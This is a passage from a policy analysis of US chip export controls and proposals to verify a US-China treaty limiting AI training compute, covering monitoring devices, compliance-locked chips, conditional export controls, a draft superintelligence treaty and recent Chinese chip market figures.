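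All of these methods depend on equipment, and each side may distrust equipment made by the other. An American inspector could not rely on a Huawei chip's report of its own work, because Huawei might have designed the chip to give false reports. A Chinese inspector would have the same doubt about Nvidia chips in Texas. If China used Nvidia chips, the Americans might believe the reports, but the Chinese could worry that the chips were also being used to spy on them.

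Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, but they might miss the altered chips if a state had altered only some of them.

Many researchers therefore want to leave the AI chips unchanged and put the monitoring in separate, simpler devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same open design, watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. The host would also limit how much data each device could send. A device that measures power or copies traffic doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several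 years to become widespread. Several months seems optimistic for a complete system, because Baker and colleagues warn that precise accounts may need a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

Inspectors would also need a place to re-run the host's work where they could not steal it. One proposal is a small *trusted cluster* that each side secures against the other. The inspecting state supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The host guards the room, blocks radio signals, controls the cables and searches people as they leave, so that only a short verdict can get out. Harack and colleagues describe a similar data centre that both states would build and run together.

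But the supplier problem arises again inside the cluster, because the most accurate way to repeat work from Huawei chips is to use Huawei chips, which the American inspectors distrust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips, or that inspectors could calculate how a Huawei chip should perform and look for discrepancies. Inspectors could also simulate the chip on other hardware, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself, so it would work only for very small samples.

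Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for shared trust. In their design, a passive optical splitter divides the light in the cable that carries hashes to the inspectors, so the host receives an identical copy and can check that the cable carries nothing else. The splitter is a simple piece of glass with no software, so each side can examine it much more easily than a processor. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to hide a message. The design still assumes that someone is watching the building for other ways to send data out.

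Engineers seem to be converging on this general approach. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a Berkeley workshop on AI treaty verification where about forty people mostly agreed on a first version. The host declares its work, and inspectors check it with added devices and a cluster that can send out very little data. But Cankaya reports that mainland China had essentially no researchers working on treaty verification. That is a serious gap, because Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a device just because American engineers have published the design.

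### How much states could verify now

The 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is the most thorough assessment of what states could verify. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to split training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

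Even so, the Oxford report concludes that states could already verify some agreements, such as a joint project to which each contributes AI resources. They could also verify the sharing of chips or knowledge, if the supplier could tolerate the risk of misuse. States can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, such as the example in this section, but could after five years of serious effort. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because weapons move around and armed forces won't let rivals examine them closely.

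The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports wide disagreement among other experts about the hardware. Some think states could have a working system at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The tests described above don't resolve this. Several of the parts worked on a bench, but the probes were tested on a single chip and the network limit on four. Nobody has published a trial in which a well-funded team tried to deceive a complete system at a large data centre.

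Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that inspectors with more physical access can often do without advanced devices. If the United States and China signed the example agreement now, they could begin with declarations, chip counts, cameras and interviews. These measures would make it much harder to move thousands of chips unnoticed, but would provide only weak evidence of what the chips had computed.

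### Who controls the keys, updates and off switch

Some proposed devices would enforce the rules as well as check compliance. Baker and colleagues describe "compliance-locked" chips, which slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed permit. Chips in secret data centres would soon become useless without permits, but whoever signs the permits would have great power.

If the United States alone held the key for signing the permits that Nvidia chips in China need to run, it could stop issuing permits during a trade dispute and shut down data centres that had broken no rules. This off switch would let it deny China the use of chips already delivered, which it can't do by refusing an export licence.

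An update could add an off switch to a device that was built without one. With secure boot, the manufacturer usually decides which system software a chip may run, so a monitor that only logs a chip's work could later be changed to slow the chip down. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to let the inspecting party make that decision instead, but this would give a rival government the same power. As with location checks, anyone with a copy of a device's signing keys could also forge its reports.

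*Hardware-Level Governance* describes proposals to share this control by allowing a training run to begin only after every party has signed. Each government could then stop the other from starting a new run, but neither could shut down the other's data centres by itself. This is far more restrictive than the example agreement, which lets a state train whatever it likes as long as it declares the large runs.

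Baker and colleagues suggest another arrangement that suits such an agreement better. A small group of the host's own chips would issue the permits, and inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would know about every permit but couldn't refuse one. The host might still fear that someone would sabotage these chips, so it could keep spares in a secure place.

A simple power sensor is safest with no connection to the chip's controls, because then no update could turn it into an off switch. More complicated devices will need updates to fix security flaws. The two governments could require that both sign each update, but then an urgent fix at an American data centre would have to wait for China's approval.

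## Combining chip denial with agreed monitoring

A government that restricts AI chip sales can still sell to buyers who accept monitoring. Treaty members can also monitor each other's chips while refusing to supply non-members. Both kinds of scheme combine denial with consent, and the four questions from the first section help show how much a scheme relies on each.

### More chips for buyers who accept security features

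A *conditional export control* restricts a product less if it has security features that the exporting government has asked for. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, proposes one that would make smuggling harder. It amends the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a company in a middle tier of countries receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The proposal would cut this allowance to 200 in less trusted countries, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, but companies there could still receive 1,700 if BIS had certified the chips as highly secure.

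To get a certificate, a chipmaker would have to show either that the exporter and BIS could regularly check that the chip was not in a forbidden country, or that the chip would slow down sharply if moved to one. Whichever feature the chipmaker used, removing it would also have to be costly or leave traces. BIS would certify each chip model once, and the chipmaker would be responsible for proving that the feature was sound.

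At the rate used in the previous section, a buyer with the larger allowance of 1,700 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 days, while a buyer with the smaller allowance of 200 would need about 145 days.

The lower allowance is a weaker barrier to smugglers than it looks. Someone who wants 17,000 chips would need 85 shell companies, up from ten under the old allowance. Burga says a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so 85 would cost very little compared with the chips, which were worth about $425 million at the prices Burga uses. The extra companies would mainly give investigators more chances to notice something odd.

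Burga cites a 2016 BIS rule as a successful precedent. It exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard. But customers had their own reason to want encryption, since it protects their data. A location check mostly protects the exporting government, so buyers may need a bigger reward to accept it.

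The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody can adopt the amendment as written. The idea would still fit the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries. Four of them (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) are on Burga's list. BIS could waive or ease the licence requirement for certified chips.

In this design, the chipmaker consents by applying for a certificate, and the buyer consents by choosing the certified chip. Neither step requires the consent of the buyer's government. If Malaysia ordered its data centres not to answer location checks, Malaysian companies would lose the larger allowance, although they could still apply for licences. The design is therefore a denial regime that offers better terms to buyers who accept monitoring. Burga would not extend those terms to China or Russia, because a determined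 state might defeat the security features.

### A treaty with an embargo around it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that includes China. The treaty would stop governments and companies from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus.

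Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve it in writing. Members would put every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared building within 120 days and accept continuous checks there. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the host would have to switch them off.

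Countries outside the coalition would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the machines that make them. They could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor them, but the coalition could stop that too. A country that joined would get a presumption of approval for chip purchases, which Scher and colleagues describe as a positive incentive.

For a country such as Brazil, the incentive to join would also be a threat, because refusing would end its supply of AI chips from every member and leave it worse off than before the negotiations. If it tried to build forbidden AI on its own, it could face sanctions and possibly stronger action to disrupt the project. If it joined, it would have little say over later changes, since only Council members could veto them. Brazil would be more like a buyer accepting conditions of sale than a great power signing New START.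 But the treaty would be more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would accept the same training limits as Brazil.

The draft comes close to cooperative verification between Washington and Beijing, since each could refuse and each has something the other wants. It would also turn part of today's American embargo into a shared veto, because the Council would have to agree unanimously to any sale of chipmaking machines, even between members. Washington could keep blocking sales of Dutch lithography machines to China, and Beijing could block their sale to factories in the United States. Scher and colleagues treat these machines more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner leaves the treaty.

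| | Conditional export control | Draft treaty, for members | Draft treaty, for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent does it need? | The chipmaker's and the buyer's | Each member government's | Only the suppliers' |
| Whose rule or promise is under test? | American export rules | The members' promise to limit AI training | The members' promise not to supply outsiders |
| Who receives the information? | The exporter and BIS | The treaty's technical body, the United States and China | The members and their intelligence agencies |
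| What follows if someone refuses access? | The licence-free allowance stays at 200 chips | Inspectors withhold approval or the host must switch off its chips | No chips, and possibly sanctions |

The United States has made deals to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in exchange for oversight. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly require buyers of nuclear equipment to accept IAEA safeguards.

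### Fewer governments to persuade

Both designs include denial, but it is less obvious whether existing US controls on China make an agreement with China more likely.

Scher and Thiergart offer one reason to think that chip denial can make agreed monitoring easier. Counting chips requires access that governments are reluctant to give, and if export controls keep most chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to agree to it. This is a good argument for controls on countries that have few chips so far, but a weaker one for controls on China, which already has too many chips to be left out of an agreement.

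Denial also makes the chips inside China harder to count. A Chinese company that declared smuggled servers would expose its suppliers, because American inspectors could trace the serial numbers. Negotiators might have to promise that neither side would use declarations to prosecute smugglers, and Congress might dislike that promise.

The controls also give Washington something to trade. When it allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, China reportedly relaxed its controls on critical minerals. An American negotiator could in principle offer better chips in return for inspections.

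Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will stay valuable enough to bargain with. It argues that smuggling weakens the controls, that better software lets developers do more with less computing power, and that smaller models can bring much of AI's economic benefit. It also says American policy changes too often for allies to plan around. Chatham House would keep export controls but add limits on training compute, restrictions on how people can query models, and checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. Countries would have to share these rules, because evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national rules.

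A supplier doesn't need a permanent advantage to bargain, though. If Chinese companies will be short of good chips for the next three years, Beijing has a reason to make a deal during those years. The point about software is stronger, but it also counts against agreements that limit compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²², so inspectors would have to enforce a limit 27 times lower to stop the same model. The draft treaty tries to slow this by restricting research on better training methods. Without such restrictions, denying chips and counting them both become less useful over time, which is a reason to use the leverage early.

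A third possible benefit is practice. Avellar, writing for IAPS, expects that methods tested on exports could later help to monitor an agreement. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, considered location checks useful for deciding which chips to investigate. But at the time, Nvidia's own location software appeared to work only on its newer Blackwell chips, which would have excluded the H200, the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Export checks also provide no practice at inspecting Huawei chips or admitting Chinese inspectors to an American data centre, and a treaty would need both.

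### A rival that stops buying

The main opposing argument comes from Tang and Tran, who expect tighter checks on customers to raise a country's fears of espionage and give it a reason to rely on its own computing. Each extra layer of monitoring may therefore shorten the period in which American companies have any influence over Chinese AI.

China's summons of Nvidia over alleged tracking features shows that it at least says it has such fears. But export controls probably did not create most of the distrust. Neither government would base a treaty on chips that only the other had examined, whatever their history, which is why engineers have proposed monitoring devices that both sides can vet. Denial could still do lasting damage if Chinese officials came to see every such device as the first step towards an off switch.

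A switch to Chinese chips would also undermine the draft treaty. Its authors think chip production is easy to monitor because so few companies make the most advanced processors, their memory and the lithography machines, but they acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain. As that supply chain grows, inspectors will have to cover more factories, and they will need Beijing's permission for each one.

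Denial can also reduce the supplier's interest in an agreement. Scher and Thiergart observe that strong export controls and very good security for model weights might let the United States manage the most advanced AI through domestic regulation alone, at least for a while. A government that believes this has little reason to let Chinese inspectors in. The country that is behind may want an agreement more. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control partly because it would slow everyone else while China caught up.

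The leading country might still want limits if it feared the technology more than it feared its rival. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That would leave little time to make a dangerous system safe, so the United States would have a reason to negotiate even while it was ahead, but only if its leaders took the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues wrote that U.S. leaders did not at the time.

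### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Dodge and Hochberg also reject the idea of agreed limits. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and a treaty can cap. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They want the United States to deny chips, chipmaking machines, cloud access and skilled people to China and its allies as broadly as possible. They cite estimates that the West will keep its hold on these supplies for another five to ten years. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

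The legal brief example is a strong objection to any treaty about how people use finished models, but a much weaker one to a cap on the size of training runs. Inspectors can check such a cap by counting chips and the hours they run, without knowing what the model is for. Scher and colleagues similarly say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is misusing an old one.

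Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on chips being scarce objects that officials can track. They admit that current enforcement has gaps, citing a fraud case in Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through the cloud. If officials can't track chips well enough for a treaty, they may also struggle to track them for a much broader embargo.

A good answer to this, which Dodge and Hochberg don't give, is that an embargo can succeed by making chips scarcer and more expensive even if thousands get through, whereas a treaty partner needs to be confident that no large secret project exists. Treaties therefore require better monitoring than denial does, although inspectors only need to catch violations large enough to matter.

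Their last objection is political. They expect American companies to obey an agreement because courts would enforce it, and the Chinese government to ignore it whenever that suited it. They also recall that the Allies knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Better sensors could help a government that is willing to act, though they would not have helped the Allies. Under the draft treaty, for example, the United States could stop approving Chinese training runs as soon as China refused access to its data.

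### What China has bought and built

American chip rules have both tightened and loosened since 2025, which allows a partial test of the argument that denying a rival chips encourages it to make its own.

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, according to Jensen Huang, quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 its share was 34%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). The table gives shipments of AI chips for data centres in China, with the earlier figures calculated from the reported percentage changes.

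| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1,210,000 | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | about 308,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| All suppliers | not given | 2,008,000 | 100% |

Nvidia shipped roughly 530,000 fewer chips than a year before and Huawei about 264,000 more, so Huawei's increase made up for about half of Nvidia's decline. Counting all chips equally overstates Huawei's contribution, because its chips are generally weaker than Nvidia's best. Most of Nvidia's 678,000 chips must have been models other than the H200, since Grunewald estimates that few H200s had reached mainland China even by November.

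Chinese manufacturers could not fill the whole gap. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that Huawei had sold out of the chip by August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. American H200s might have helped, but in November hundreds of thousands of them were sitting unused in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not let them into the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Tang and Tran mention reports that the government sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese ones.

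US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different explanation on 20 November, citing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Chinese companies did want H200s and that their government obstructed the purchases. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's acting head after Huang resigned, announced the end of H200 sales to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026).

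These figures show that Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly and that Beijing will accept a shortage to help them. They also show that an offer of H200s is now worth less to the Chinese government than many American officials probably assumed.

This evidence doesn't show that American denial caused Beijing to switch to promoting domestic chips, although the timing fits. According to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, the controls first held up H200 sales, and Beijing had made the switch by the time Trump allowed them. But China already had a long-standing policy of relying less on American technology, as Tang and Tran point out, and it might have promoted Huawei anyway.

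The loosening of January 2026 doesn't settle the question either. If denial alone were driving China's effort, allowing sales should have weakened it, but Tang and Tran saw no sign of that. Beijing might have made the effort without the controls, or the controls might already have convinced Chinese officials not to depend on a supplier that had cut them off. In either case, lifting the controls now would probably not restore the old dependence, so Washington can't count on trading chip access for inspections later.

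### What the two governments have discussed

Despite chip denial, the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former officials told Chow that such talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives the United States a reason to attend, but it may also make China reluctant to say much.

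The first discussion took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on the incident channel and on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

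Shortly before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The governments also have not said who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

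After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described no way for either side to check this. An outside observer who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer or a computer had decided on it.

The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. BIS issued its rule on remote access just before the summit, and BIS says the Treasury, which Bessent heads, helped write it. China went ahead with the meeting anyway. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

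The record does not show that pressure works, or that it does no harm. The September trade talks did not cover chip controls, so there is no sign that Washington offered to relax them in return for anything on AI safety. China may have agreed to talk because it worries about AI incidents itself, or because it wants lower tariffs. Both governments have so far avoided the subjects on which denial would matter most, such as limits on training and access to data centres.

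There is more direct evidence that a lead discourages the leader from accepting limits. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These remarks show how the two men think about the lead, but not how much of it comes from export controls. The United States also has larger AI companies and more money to invest, so a president might resist limits for the same reason even if chips were sold without restriction.

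### Selling chips for verified uses

Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries if it could verify how buyers used their chips. The H200 licences were a step in this direction because they set conditions on remote users and resale, but Washington had no reliable way to observe how the chips were used. Tang and Tran consider the conditions very hard to enforce inside China, where a company can redirect chips after import, use a shell company to hide who controls them, or share them with the armed forces.

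A cloud provider that rents out chips can see more of how they are used than a seller can, and it can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. If an American provider in Malaysia rented chips to a Chinese company for approved work, the chips would stay outside China, and the provider could report any training run that went over a limit.

The company could respond by spreading a large job across several providers. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group thought that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. The threshold in the November rule would then fall from about 760 H200s to about 76. Providers would have to monitor many more ordinary customers, including universities and start-ups, and compare payments and identities across accounts. Some members replied that a well-chosen threshold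 could still exclude most users from monitoring, since typical research needs far less computing than the largest training runs.

Even perfect monitoring would serve only some of the present controls' aims. It could show that a Chinese company was not designing weapons or running a training job above an agreed size, but it would not stop the company from training better commercial models and catching up. American officials still say they want to stay ahead. To replace the ban on advanced chips with verified use, the US government would have to decide that preventing particular dangers mattered more than keeping its lead.

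The exchange is more realistic for a country such as Thailand, where Washington's main worry is that chips will end up in China. A chip that regularly confirmed its location would deal with much of that worry, and Washington could ease licensing in return.
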